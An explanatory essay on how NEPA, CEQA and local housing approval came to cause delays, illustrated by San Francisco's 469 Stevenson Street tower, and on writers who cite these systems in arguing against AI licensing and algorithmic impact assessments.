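# NEPA, CEQA and housing permits as a warning against AI licensing

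## How do NEPA, CEQA and housing approval work, and how did they become slow?

AI licensing would require developers to get government permission before training, releasing or deploying certain AI models. Some writers from the abundance, YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") and effective accelerationist (e/acc) movements argue that it would repeat the delays of American environmental review and local housing approval. The abundance movement blames shortages of housing, energy and infrastructure largely on rules and procedures. YIMBYs want more homebuilding, and e/acc supporters favor faster technological progress and oppose most limits on it.

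The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA) requires state and local agencies to do similar studies. Local housing approval is the mix of zoning rules, hearings and appeals a city uses to decide what an owner may build. Of the three, only housing approval is a permit system in the ordinary sense, because NEPA and CEQA add a required study to decisions that other laws already require.

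### NEPA

Congress passed NEPA in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. It applies to the government's own dams and highways, and to any other project that uses federal land or water, needs a federal regulator's approval or takes federal money. A private wind farm in federal waters therefore needs a NEPA review.

The agency in charge first chooses among three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions the agency has already found to need no individual study. If the action fits no exclusion and its effects are uncertain, the agency writes a shorter study called an environmental assessment (EA). The EA leads either to a "finding of no significant impact", after which the action can go ahead, or to a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement (EIS). The EIS describes the project, the plausible alternatives to it and the likely effects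 of each. Few projects get a full statement. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) reports an average of 142 final statements a year from 2010 to 2018, compared with about 9,300 assessments.

An EIS starts with "scoping", in which the agency invites interested parties, including opponents, to say what the study should cover. The agency then publishes a draft, collects comments, often holds hearings, and answers the comments in a final statement. The responsible official decides whether to approve the action only after these steps.

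Opponents can then challenge the approval in court. NEPA itself doesn't give anyone a right to sue, so plaintiffs rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act, which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. Plaintiffs must show that the agency's alleged failure could harm a legally protected interest of theirs, which nearby residents and environmental groups can often do. If they win, the court usually cancels the approval, and the project waits while the agency fixes its environmental review and decides again. Eli Dourado, who criticized the system in a 2023 paper for the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, points out that opponents can sometimes stall the same project this way more than once.

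NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project as long as it has properly studied the harm first. The Supreme Court settled this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State. The agency's study had predicted harm to air quality and a mule deer herd, and an appeals court had held that the agency needed a complete plan for reducing that harm before it could issue the permit. The justices unanimously disagreed. They held that an agency that has properly identified the environmental harm may decide that other benefits outweigh it, even if that decision is unwise. To win a NEPA case, an opponent therefore has to show that the study is incomplete; showing that the project is bad is not enough. Agencies usually fix an incomplete study by making it longer.

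NEPA is a short statute whose central provision requires a "detailed statement" on "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The original text doesn't mention environmental assessments, scoping or public hearings, and it doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

The first change came from the courts, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Opponents of a nuclear plant on the Chesapeake Bay challenged the commission's licensing rules, which required an environmental report to accompany each application but let the board hearing the case ignore it unless somebody raised an environmental objection. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this arrangement. It relied on NEPA's phrase "to the fullest extent possible" and held that agencies had strict procedural duties that judges would enforce. After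 the ruling, a court could overturn an agency's decision because the agency had done its environmental paperwork badly.

The White House then added requirements of its own. NEPA had created a small Council on Environmental Quality to advise the president. In 1970 Nixon ordered the council to write guidelines and told agencies to hold public hearings where appropriate, but several courts treated the guidelines as advice. In 1977 President Carter ordered the council to issue binding regulations. These regulations, issued in November 1978, introduced scoping, required agencies to seek and answer public comments on draft statements, and made a written assessment the normal route to a finding of no significant impact. Dourado reads the statute as requiring the government to inform the public but not to involve it, which is a defensible reading of the bare text. The council does not seem to have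 foreseen the burden. When it proposed the rules, it remarked that most assessments did not exceed several pages. Dourado contrasts that remark with the 4,007-page assessment for New York's plan to charge drivers entering Manhattan, an extreme example of the shorter form of review.

Critics disagree about what is to blame. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that supported the 2025 repeal of the council's regulations, argues that the 1978 rules set off aggressive review by judges. This fits the dates poorly, since *Calvert Cliffs* came seven years earlier, when the council had issued only guidelines. By Dourado's account, another appeals court had in effect removed the word "major" from the statute by 1974. The regulations gave plaintiffs more steps to challenge, but agencies already faced the threat of lawsuits.

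That threat shaped the documents, because judges in these cases take what lawyers call a "hard look" at the whole record and may set a decision aside if the agency left out one factor the court thinks relevant. An official who omits a chapter to save some time may lose the project. Liscow reports that the average impact statement grew from around 400 pages in the late 1970s to around 1,700, appendices included, and that many agencies study alternatives in their assessments more fully than the rules require, to lower the risk of losing in court.

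Liscow wants to reform NEPA but keep it, and he thinks the same pressure has done some good. Officials now have to give their reasons on the record, where the public and judges can examine them. After NEPA, new inner-city highways were also much less likely to follow existing and often destructive plans, though he notes that NEPA may not have been the cause.

### CEQA

California's statute, CEQA, resembles NEPA, and at first it seemed to cover only public works. In 1972 the state's supreme court decided *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors of Mono County*. The county had given a developer a permit for condominiums and shops in the ski town of Mammoth Lakes without studying the environmental effects, and it argued that CEQA did not apply because the developer was private. The court held that a "project" under the act includes private activity that needs a government permit, and the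 legislature added that interpretation to the statute later that year. *Friends of Mammoth* made environmental review part of ordinary homebuilding in California, because few apartment buildings need a federal permit but nearly all need a local one.

CEQA review follows steps similar to the federal ones. A local agency first decides whether the activity counts as a project, and then whether it is exempt. An activity is exempt if the legislature has excluded it or if it belongs to one of more than two dozen categories that state officials regard as harmless, such as minor alterations to existing buildings. If no exemption applies, the agency does an initial study. If it finds no significant effect, it issues a short document called a negative declaration. Otherwise it prepares an environmental impact report (EIR), the counterpart of the federal EIS. It publishes a draft, takes comments, responds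 to them in writing and votes formally to certify the result.

CEQA imposes a duty to reduce environmental impacts "to the extent feasible", according to the California Senate Committee on Housing's *AB 1633* (2023), a staff analysis of a housing bill. *Robertson* found no such duty in NEPA. Under CEQA, an agency may still approve a project that will do unavoidable damage if it formally states that other considerations override the damage. But the duty lets opponents argue that the agency overlooked a feasible way to reduce an effect, in addition to arguing that the study missed one, and what counts as feasible is usually open to dispute.

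Politicians also play a larger role in CEQA than in NEPA. When an unelected planning commission certifies an environmental report for a housing project, opponents can appeal to the elected city council, whose members need their votes. According to slides from SPUR (2022), a Bay Area planning group, this appeal comes from the idea that elected officials should control environmental review so that voters can hold them accountable.

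### Housing approval and the role of discretion

Zoning sets in advance what can be built on a piece of land, including whether it can be homes or shops, how tall and dense it can be, and how far it must be from the street. A builder who complies with zoning often still needs one or more permits, which come in two kinds.

Officials must grant a ministerial approval if the application meets fixed written standards. City staff check the plans against those standards, and no vote is held. Officials may use their own judgment to refuse a discretionary approval or attach conditions to it. The discretionary process normally involves public notice and a hearing before a planning commission, and the losing side may appeal to the city council and then to a court. According to the Senate committee's analysis, most large housing projects in California cannot use the ministerial route.

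CEQA applies to discretionary approvals, in which officials can reject a project or insist on a smaller building. It generally does not apply to ministerial approvals, because an environmental study exists to inform a choice, and staff who must issue a permit have no choice to make. A city that keeps the power to judge each residential building therefore also brings each one under CEQA, which exposes it to environmental appeals and lawsuits. A law that makes approval ministerial removes both the hearing and the environmental review.

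### The case of 469 Stevenson Street

In November 2017 the developer Build Inc. applied to put a 27-story tower on a parking lot in San Francisco's South of Market district. The tower would hold 495 apartments, 73 of them reserved for lower-income tenants.

The project, which supporters often describe as complying with zoning, was lawful only with the help of state law, and it depended on officials' votes. The site lay in a district with a 160-foot height limit, and the tower would rise to 274 feet. A state law entitles builders who include affordable homes to extra density and to exceptions from local standards. According to the San Francisco Planning Department's *Executive Summary* (2021), Build Inc. used that law to seek 42.5% more floor area, a concession on height, and waivers of six other standards, including those on bulk, rear yards and wind. Without the bonus, the building would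 have had 347 apartments. The developer also needed two discretionary approvals from the city, one because of the project's size and one for additional floor space. The department recommended approval and judged the tower consistent, on balance, with the city's plans.

Those votes made the project subject to CEQA. In an initial study released in October 2019, the city concluded that the tower might have significant effects on air quality, wind and shadow, and that only these needed a full environmental impact report. The draft appeared in March 2020. After 60 days of public comment and a year spent on responses, the Planning Commission certified the final report on July 29, 2021, by four votes to two, and approved the project.

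A month later a neighborhood group, the Yerba Buena Neighborhood Consortium, appealed to the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature. On October 26 the Board voted eight to three to reverse the certification, according to its motion *Conditionally Reversing the Final Environmental Impact Report Certification*. It adopted its written reasons seven weeks later.

In its *Findings Reversing the Final Environmental Impact Report Certification*, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors said the city's planners had not studied three subjects enough: the historic districts next door, the ground and the foundation, and gentrification with the displacement of current residents. It found the report adequate on everything else. A cautious reader might well have wanted more on the foundation, because the developer had told the Planning Commission that it did not yet know whether piers would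 be needed, and the planners had relied on future compliance with building codes. The gentrification objection is weaker still. The planners had answered that social effects do not count under CEQA unless they cause a physical change, and the Board replied that the planners should have studied what physical changes displacement might cause. That reasoning can turn almost any objection to a building into an environmental question. 48 Hills' *In dramatic move, supes block huge luxury housing project in Soma* (2021), a report sympathetic to the opponents, presented the vote as a defense of one of the neighborhood's last affordable areas against market-rate development, which is a serious argument about housing policy but has little to do with the environment.

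According to the same report, the vote did not kill the project. The Board had asked for more study rather than rejecting it, which mattered legally because California's Housing Accountability Act of 1982 requires a city to find a specific harm to public health or safety before it rejects housing that meets its objective standards. In its letter *San Francisco* (November 2021), the California Department of Housing and Community Development called the result an "effective denial" and demanded written findings. YIMBY Law, a pro-housing litigation group, sued, but according to its own account of the case, *469 Stevenson*, the court initially ruled that the city had not broken the law.

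The planners' new draft, published in November 2022, found that the effects on all three subjects would be less than significant. The California Department of Housing and Community Development wrote again, saying in a letter of support, *469 Stevenson* (2022), that the Board had delayed the project by more than 12 months with "no discernible benefit". The city's description of the new draft gives the Board slightly more support, because it mentions that construction vibration could damage neighboring historic buildings, and that the developer would have to monitor and repair any damage. The Planning Commission approved the tower again on April 20, 2023, almost eighteen months after the Board's vote, according to Mission Local's *SF, rebuked by state, revives controversial housing projects* (2023).

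According to SFYIMBY's *Entitlement Extension Requested for 469 Stevenson Street in SoMa, San Francisco* (2026), the site was still a parking lot in March 2026, when the developer, Build Inc., asked the city to extend the approval to May 2029 and cut the affordable share from 19% to 15%. Build Inc. blamed a difficult housing market and restrictive financing. The record doesn't show whether the Board's vote delayed the project until it could no longer get financing. The project might have stalled anyway, since Build Inc. held a valid approval for almost three years without breaking ground.

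The Board's intervention added about eighteen months and made the case notorious, but the ordinary process before it, from first application to first certification, had already taken three years and eight months.

### What the systems have in common

All three systems use open-ended standards. Officials and judges must decide whether an effect is "significant", a measure "feasible" or a study adequate, and a builder cannot be sure of the answer until they rule. Liscow notes that German courts, by contrast, set aside a permit only if the error in the assessment was obvious and influenced the result. A ministerial permit is a simpler way to avoid the uncertainty, because officials apply a written rule instead of using their judgment.

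These processes also have many veto points, meaning steps at which someone can stop or delay a project, and an opponent needs to succeed at only one of them. The Stevenson Street tower needed a certified report, a review of its density bonus and two discretionary approvals, then faced an appeal to the Board and a possible court case.

Outside parties can bring the challenge, and their motives need not be environmental. Dourado points to the head of a solar company who sued over two offshore wind farms under NEPA, citing both his enjoyment of migratory birds and his company's economic interests. In *AB 1633 CEQA Reform by Leveraging the Housing Accountability Act* (2023), the law firm Cox Castle describes California's AB 1633, which grew out of the Stevenson Street case, as the first statute to let a developer expressly challenge how a city had handled a CEQA decision. Before it, a city faced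 a much greater legal risk from neighbors if it approved a building on a thin study than from the developer if it kept studying.

Finally, officials face little or no penalty for delay. The supervisors who voted for another year of review at Stevenson Street risked, at most, losing an election. Under the Housing Accountability Act, a court can fine a city at least $10,000 for each home, and five times as much for bad faith, which for Stevenson Street would have meant nearly $5 million or nearly $25 million. But the court can impose the fine only if it has found a violation and the city has then ignored its order for 60 days, and in 2021 it was unclear whether demanding more study could be a violation at all.

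## How much delay do these reviews cause, and what have reforms changed?

The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) looked at 1,276 full NEPA reviews, called environmental impact statements, that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. The median time from the notice opening a review to the decision on the project was 3.5 years. Critics of NEPA often cite the average, which was 4.5 years because a few very slow reviews pull it up.

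Reviews have become faster since then. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024. However, the council now stops counting at the final statement, before the decision. Under its old method, the average for 2021 to 2024 was 3.8 years and the median was 2.5, so comparing 4.5 years with 2.2 overstates the improvement.

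Elapsed time can also include delays that the review didn't cause. The council did not subtract pauses, which can happen when an applicant changes the plans or loses funding. Agencies must normally wait 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but the average gap was 5.3 months. The council inferred that something other than its own rules was delaying those decisions.

### The dispute over the typical review

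Jamie Pleune, a legal scholar who defends NEPA, gave a lower figure in a 2023 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. She put the Forest Service's median time for an impact statement at 2.8 years, using records of 41,000 NEPA decisions of all kinds from 2004 to 2020. She chose the Forest Service because, she wrote, no other agency keeps comprehensive and reliable data at every level of review.

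Mackenzie and Ruiz of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants NEPA reformed, replied in a guest post on the economics writer Noah Smith's blog. They pointed out that the Forest Service had handled only two of the 90 clean energy projects that needed an impact statement over the previous 13 years. They preferred the council's 4.5-year average, arguing that the slowest reviews tend to concern the most important projects.

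Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between averages and medians. The two figures are 1.7 years apart, but using the council's median of 3.5 years instead of its average narrows the gap to 0.7 years. The choice of agency can explain only about that much, and even this estimate is rough because the periods differ. The median is the better guide to what an ordinary project faces, as the council now says. But an investor also has to worry about unusually long reviews, and the median is little help with those. Of the 1,903 statements finished from 2010 to 2024, 542 took two years or less, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

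Reviews of energy projects are not necessarily slower than Forest Service reviews, although Mackenzie and Ruiz are right that the Forest Service is unrepresentative. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) covers 355 projects whose final statements appeared between 2010 and 2018. Solar projects spent an average of 2.4 years in review, less than Pleune's median for the Forest Service, while new highways averaged 9.6 years.

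### How many projects face a long review

Under NEPA, most federal actions receive categorical exclusions, few require assessments, and even fewer require full impact statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building a Comprehensive NEPA Database to Facilitate Innovation* cites estimates of 94% exclusions, 5% assessments and 1% impact statements. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) found that agencies used categorical exclusions for 91% of federal energy actions.

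Defenders of NEPA take such percentages as proof that the law rarely obstructs projects. Mackenzie and Ruiz answer that the total includes many trivial actions that aren't projects, such as paying Treasury staff. They estimate about 230,000 exclusions a year. Other researchers' estimates for all NEPA decisions run from about 51,000 to 145,000, so the true total is uncertain. Whatever the total, a count that gives a payroll decision the same weight as a pipeline is a poor measure of how much construction the law affects. In the Clean Air Task Force data, larger solar projects also get closer scrutiny than small ones. This is how the law is meant to work, but it means that the share of investment under review exceeds the share of actions.

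Environmental assessments, the shorter reviews, can still be slow. The Council on Environmental Quality reports that the Department of Transportation's assessments averaged 9.6 months, but that figure leaves out slow ones because it covers only assessments that both began and ended between 2021 and 2023. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* reports that 13 of 19 solar projects with an assessment needed more than a year.

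### Lawsuits

Estimates of how often NEPA leads to lawsuits depend on which decisions are counted. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that opponents challenge about one NEPA decision in 450. Mackenzie and Ruiz put the rate at about one in 27 when categorical exclusions are left out. Among the large projects in Bennon and Wilson's sample, all of which had a full impact statement, 28% faced a lawsuit before they were complete, and 89% of those involved a NEPA claim.

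The rate varied widely by type of project, and the types with more lawsuits tended to have shorter reviews:

| Type of project | Share facing a lawsuit | Average time in review |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipelines | 50% | 2 years |
| Transmission lines | 31% | Just under 4 years |
| New highways | 26% | 9.6 years |

Bennon and Wilson suggest that the source of funding explains the pattern. A private energy developer loses money while it waits, so it would rather finish the study and risk a lawsuit. A highway department, which spends public funds, can keep revising the study to make it safe from lawsuits. They did not test this explanation, and some of the categories are small. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, found a different order for renewables, with nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind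 projects facing a challenge.

Once a case starts, it usually lasts more than a year. Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 federal cases, found that the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and that 7% spent more than six years. Liscow reports that the median case lasts 18 months even when the challenger loses on every point, and 2.5 years when the challenger wins on one, before any appeal. Construction may continue unless a judge stops it, but lenders may withhold funding even without an injunction. The council's surveys for 2001 to 2013, which Bennon and Wilson cite, recorded an average of 115 lawsuits and 32 injunctions a year.

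Agencies win most court cases. In the Breakthrough Institute's data, 26% of the rulings found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. McKinsey's *Unlocking US federal permitting* puts the agencies' success rate on appeal at 80% for 2013 to 2022.

The Breakthrough Institute concludes that NEPA lawsuits mostly obstruct projects. Eric Biber, an environmental law scholar, objected in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) that the data cannot support this. The institute's study includes only cases with a decision in a commercial legal database, so it probably misses quick settlements and overstates how long cases last. The plaintiffs' low success rate also doesn't show that their suits were frivolous, since it depends partly on which disputes settle and what it costs to sue. Biber is right about both, but a builder can still lose 18 months to a lawsuit that fails.

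### Review and the other causes of delay

*The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026), a review of the evidence for an economics conference in November, concludes that federal permitting is a substantial drag on infrastructure, but that nobody can reliably say how large. Researchers cannot observe the projects that developers never proposed, and officials might carry out many of the currently required studies even if Congress repealed the laws. Bagley attributes most of the cost to the defensive work that agencies and developers do to avoid losing in court, which would mean that the number of lawsuits understates their effect.

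Other obstacles matter too. Every project Bennon and Wilson studied had a final impact statement by 2018, yet by fall 2022 only 47% were operating. Another 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning and 14% had been canceled. Lawsuits could account for all the projects still in planning or canceled only if nearly every project challenged in court had failed to start. Bennon and Wilson also cite research showing that value added per American construction worker fell by 40% between 1970 and 2020. That decline covers the whole industry, including private building that never goes through NEPA.

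Pleune blames clean energy delays on understaffed agencies and the difficulty of building transmission lines between states. Mackenzie and Ruiz accept that transmission is a bottleneck, with the full process taking ten years on average, but they argue that agencies are understaffed largely because the required work has grown so much. Both explanations can be true, and hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue in either case.

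### What review achieves

The benefits are even harder to measure than the delay. Bennon and Wilson think NEPA has probably helped the environment, because officials who must study a harm will sometimes avoid it, but they say no one can show this without a comparison country that never passed the law. Liscow points to fossil fuel projects that NEPA stopped, and to preliminary evidence that studying more alternatives reduces some kinds of damage. He is less impressed by its fairness, citing his own finding that richer areas got the more expensive highways after 1970.

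Biber adds that fear of a lawsuit may lead agencies to improve projects that never reach court. Critics make a similar argument about harm, pointing to projects that developers never propose. Both effects go unrecorded, so neither side can be very certain about the net result.

The Smokey Project shows how hard it can be to judge a single case. In 2012 the Forest Service finished its paperwork for thinning and controlled burning on about 7,000 acres of a California forest. An environmental group sued the next year over the northern spotted owl, and in 2017 a judge halted the work, agreeing that the agency had not properly examined the effects on the owl. The group had found a real gap in the study, and the agency supplied more information before winning on appeal in June 2019. In 2020 a wildfire burned the entire site. The Breakthrough Institute presents this as a lawsuit that hurt the owl,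 but concedes that nobody can determine how much the delay contributed to a fire of more than a million acres.

### Housing in California

The best-known official figures on housing come from an October 2023 review of San Francisco's approval process by the California Department of Housing and Community Development. According to the review, projects waited an average of 523 days for planning approval and 605 days for building permits, the longest times in the state. More than half the wait therefore came after planning approval, the stage when CEQA review normally takes place. San Francisco treats even building permits as discretionary, which lets neighbors appeal again.

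Researchers disagree about how much of California's housing delay CEQA lawsuits cause. Jennifer Hernandez of the law firm Holland & Knight found that suits filed in 2020 challenged about 48,000 homes, close to half the number the state builds in a year. That figure includes every challenged home, whether or not the suit stopped it from being built, and one suit against a large plan can add thousands.

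Moira O'Neill, Giulia Gualco-Nelson and Eric Biber studied approved projects instead of lawsuits, looking at housing developments of five or more units in San Francisco, Oakland, San Jose, Palo Alto and Redwood City in the mid-2010s. All five cities required discretionary approval for every such development, even if it complied with zoning. Few developments needed a full environmental impact report and few went to court, but approval times differed greatly between cities applying the same state law. The researchers concluded that local land-use rules largely determine whether and how environmental review happens.

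This is better evidence on the usual cause of delay because it includes projects nobody sued over. It cannot rule out that fear of a CEQA suit made cities and developers more cautious. But 469 Stevenson Street fits this evidence well, since opponents delayed the tower without going to court.

### Does the data center boom show that America can build?

The huge data centers now going up across the country show that Americans can still build large things. We can learn much less from them about NEPA, because a data center on private land often needs no federal money or approval and so escapes review. For those that do need federal permits, the administration has tried to speed up permitting through an executive order listed in the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026).

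Data center companies can also choose where to build. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, let companies build them in many areas without a discretionary vote until March 2025. A developer who wants to build housing in San Francisco has to go through that city's approval process. So the data center boom is better evidence that construction is fast where approval is easy than that approval doesn't matter, although the enormous sums invested would have helped construction anywhere.

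### What the reforms have changed

In June 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year for an assessment. Applicants can ask a court to enforce these deadlines, and agencies can extend them. The Council on Environmental Quality said in January 2025 that it was too early to judge the effect, and its figures offer little evidence so far that the deadlines have sped up reviews. The median time to finish a statement had already dropped from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021. The share of statements finished within two years was 41% in 2024, the same as in 2022, before the law passed. Most of the 2024 statements had begun under the old rules, so later data may look better. The law also limited the documents' length, and the Clean Air Task Force found a modest reduction in pages for energy projects.

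In 2025 Congress let applicants pay for shorter review deadlines. An applicant who pays 125% of the cost of the study gets a one-year deadline for an impact statement and 180 days for an assessment, according to Carlton Fields' *NEPA are new developments actually speeding federal permit reviews*.

The Supreme Court tried to reduce agencies' risk of losing in court with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), a dispute over a railway in Utah. It told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a NEPA study must cover. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's review of dozens of later decisions, found that lower courts consistently followed that instruction, with a handful of exceptions. Agencies' win rate has not yet clearly risen. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 32 federal appeals decisions in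 2025, of which agencies won 22 outright, lost three and split six. However, some of those decisions came before the ruling, and a change in which cases people bring could hide its effect.

The White House also withdrew the council's binding regulations in April 2025, leaving each agency to write its own procedures. The statute and the right to sue remained in place. By June 2026 agencies had adopted 195 categorical exclusions since the start of the administration, according to the White House, but that count does not measure how much sooner projects were finished.

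The largest change came only days ago, on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The law followed years of negotiation between senators of both parties, Portuondo reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026). It cuts the time for suing over energy projects from several years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The shorter deadline may matter less than it appears to, because projects in the Breakthrough Institute's data typically faced their first challenge within six months of approval, so many opponents would only have to file a little sooner. Bagley, writing a month before the signing, expected little from filing deadlines or time limits on reviews, and much more from changes to what agencies stand to lose in court. The Federation of American Scientists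 argues in *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) that reform will also require money to rebuild the agencies' staff.

California took a more direct route with AB 130, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June 2025. The law exempts most urban housing from CEQA if it fits local plans and meets conditions on the site and, for taller buildings, on wages. A companion law, SB 131, exempts other projects such as health clinics and day care centers. For housing that misses an exemption on a single point, it also limits the city's review to the effects of that point. If CEQA is the main obstacle, approvals should now speed up sharply, but if O'Neill and her colleagues are right, they should speed up less in cities that keep their discretionary hearings. The results won't be a clean test of either view, because AB 130 also gives cities a short deadline for deciding on exempt projects, and a developer with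 a quick approval still has to find a loan.

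## Who uses the comparison against AI rules, and what do they argue?

American politicians and AI executives have proposed licensing AI several times since 2023, but Congress has not passed any of the proposals. The writers who compare AI rules with NEPA and zoning have mostly objected to milder laws that make companies audit their systems or report on the harms those systems might cause.

### What the licensing proposals would have required

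On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would start regulating AI by creating a new federal agency. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, the agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Altman didn't say in that answer how capable a system would have to be to need a license. Congress didn't create the agency, and Altman later turned against the idea. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he warned that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*.

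Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI licensing law in September 2023. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body and get a license from it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Applicants would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could have audited any applicant.

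Congress never enacted the framework, which leaves out most of the details that would determine how slow licensing would be. It sets no deadline for decisions and no safety standard for models, and it doesn't specify whether each new model would need its own license. It would have let people sue AI companies over harms, but it doesn't mention lawsuits to overturn a license.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its Mythos model to the public because the model could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. The New York Times reported in May that the Trump administration, which had promised to deregulate AI, was considering having several agencies review new models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, said the plan would give the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director first access to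 the models and effectively require government sign-off.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in late May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, had called Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a "voluntary" review could become a de facto licensing regime. The order Trump signed on June 2 was weaker than earlier drafts. It set 30 days of early government access to new models, down from 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

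The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers choose whether to give the government access to models that the director of the National Security Agency has designated for their advanced cyber capabilities. One clause states that the relevant section does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for new models.

Within weeks, the government was restricting access to models anyway. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that banned foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models. The restrictions ended in late June, after Anthropic added security safeguards. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners. It released the model publicly on July 9 after receiving what it described as a green light, as Smillie reported in *Altman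 says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called this a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, also called it de facto licensing, but wants Congress to replace it with a clear legal process that includes judicial review. The label fits the GPT-5.6 case fairly well, because OpenAI waited for the government's approval even though the order didn't require it to wait and gave it no right enforceable in court.

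The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but does not plan to publish it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed OpenAI's next model, Astra. He told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

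By September three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether developers would need permission to release a model or could release it unless the government objected.

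### The comparison with NEPA and zoning

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the most detailed comparison with NEPA in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (April 2023), published a month before Altman called for licensing. Thierer was objecting to bills such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have required developers to submit to the Federal Trade Commission algorithmic impact assessments, which are written studies of the harms an automated system might cause. In 2022, he and Neil Chilson, a former technologist at the commission, had already warned in an essay of a coming "onslaught" of regulation on algorithmic fairness.

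Thierer, citing Eli Dourado, writes that NEPA reviews were once sometimes shorter than ten pages but now average more than 600 pages and take 4.5 years. The 4.5-year average covers only full impact statements, the slowest kind of NEPA review. Thierer predicts that applying the same model to algorithms would probably "grind AI innovation to a halt".

Thierer argues that a formal audit process would create veto points that opponents of AI could use to slow it down. Developers update some systems every week or every day, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. He adds that auditors have no agreed measure of how much privacy or safety is enough, which would leave officials free to push their own political preferences. As an example, he cites the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters and used to send stations letters asking about their programs.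 The letters put pressure on stations without the commission having to revoke a license and defend its decision in court.

Thierer's prediction assumes that officials must approve an audit before a company can go ahead. But the 2022 bill, as he describes it, would have required developers to file an assessment and try to reduce the harms they found, and he cites no provision that would have made them wait for an answer. NEPA can stop a project because a court can cancel the government's approval, and a company that needs no approval is much harder to stop this way. His argument about waiting is therefore stronger against licensing than against the bills he was discussing. He does not object to voluntary audits, which he thinks can help developers improve their systems.

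Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's science office, objects to the term "impact assessment" in *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (June 2024). An "impact" is usually a damaging blow, he writes, so the term presupposes that whatever is being assessed will do harm. He thinks environmental assessments treated construction projects as guilty until proven innocent, and that algorithmic assessments would do the same to software. He calls algorithmic assessments perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI.

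Ball's charge that supporters must prove a project harmless doesn't quite fit NEPA, because agencies may approve projects they know to be harmful. Supporters do, however, have to pay for the study and wait for it. The charge fits CEQA somewhat better, because CEQA includes a duty to reduce harm.

Ball is more persuasive about how many people these laws would cover. Many of the bills impose the duty on the business using an AI system, even if another company built it. He thought a failed Connecticut bill could have applied to electricians and plumbers.

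Ball developed this point in late 2024 in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, using an imaginary dentist and the wording of a Colorado law. The dentist asks an AI model to help with invoices and routine paperwork. In less than a minute, the model designs a system that could cut paperwork time by 80% and a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11% to 14%. The new prices might affect what patients from some protected group pay, even if the dentist intends no discrimination. The dentist would therefore probably have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan before using the system.

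The assessment must describe how the dentist intends to use the system, but the dentist is new to it and can't learn what it is good for without trying it. Ball expects larger companies to respond by centralizing decisions about AI, forbidding employees to experiment, and sticking to old plans to avoid new paperwork.

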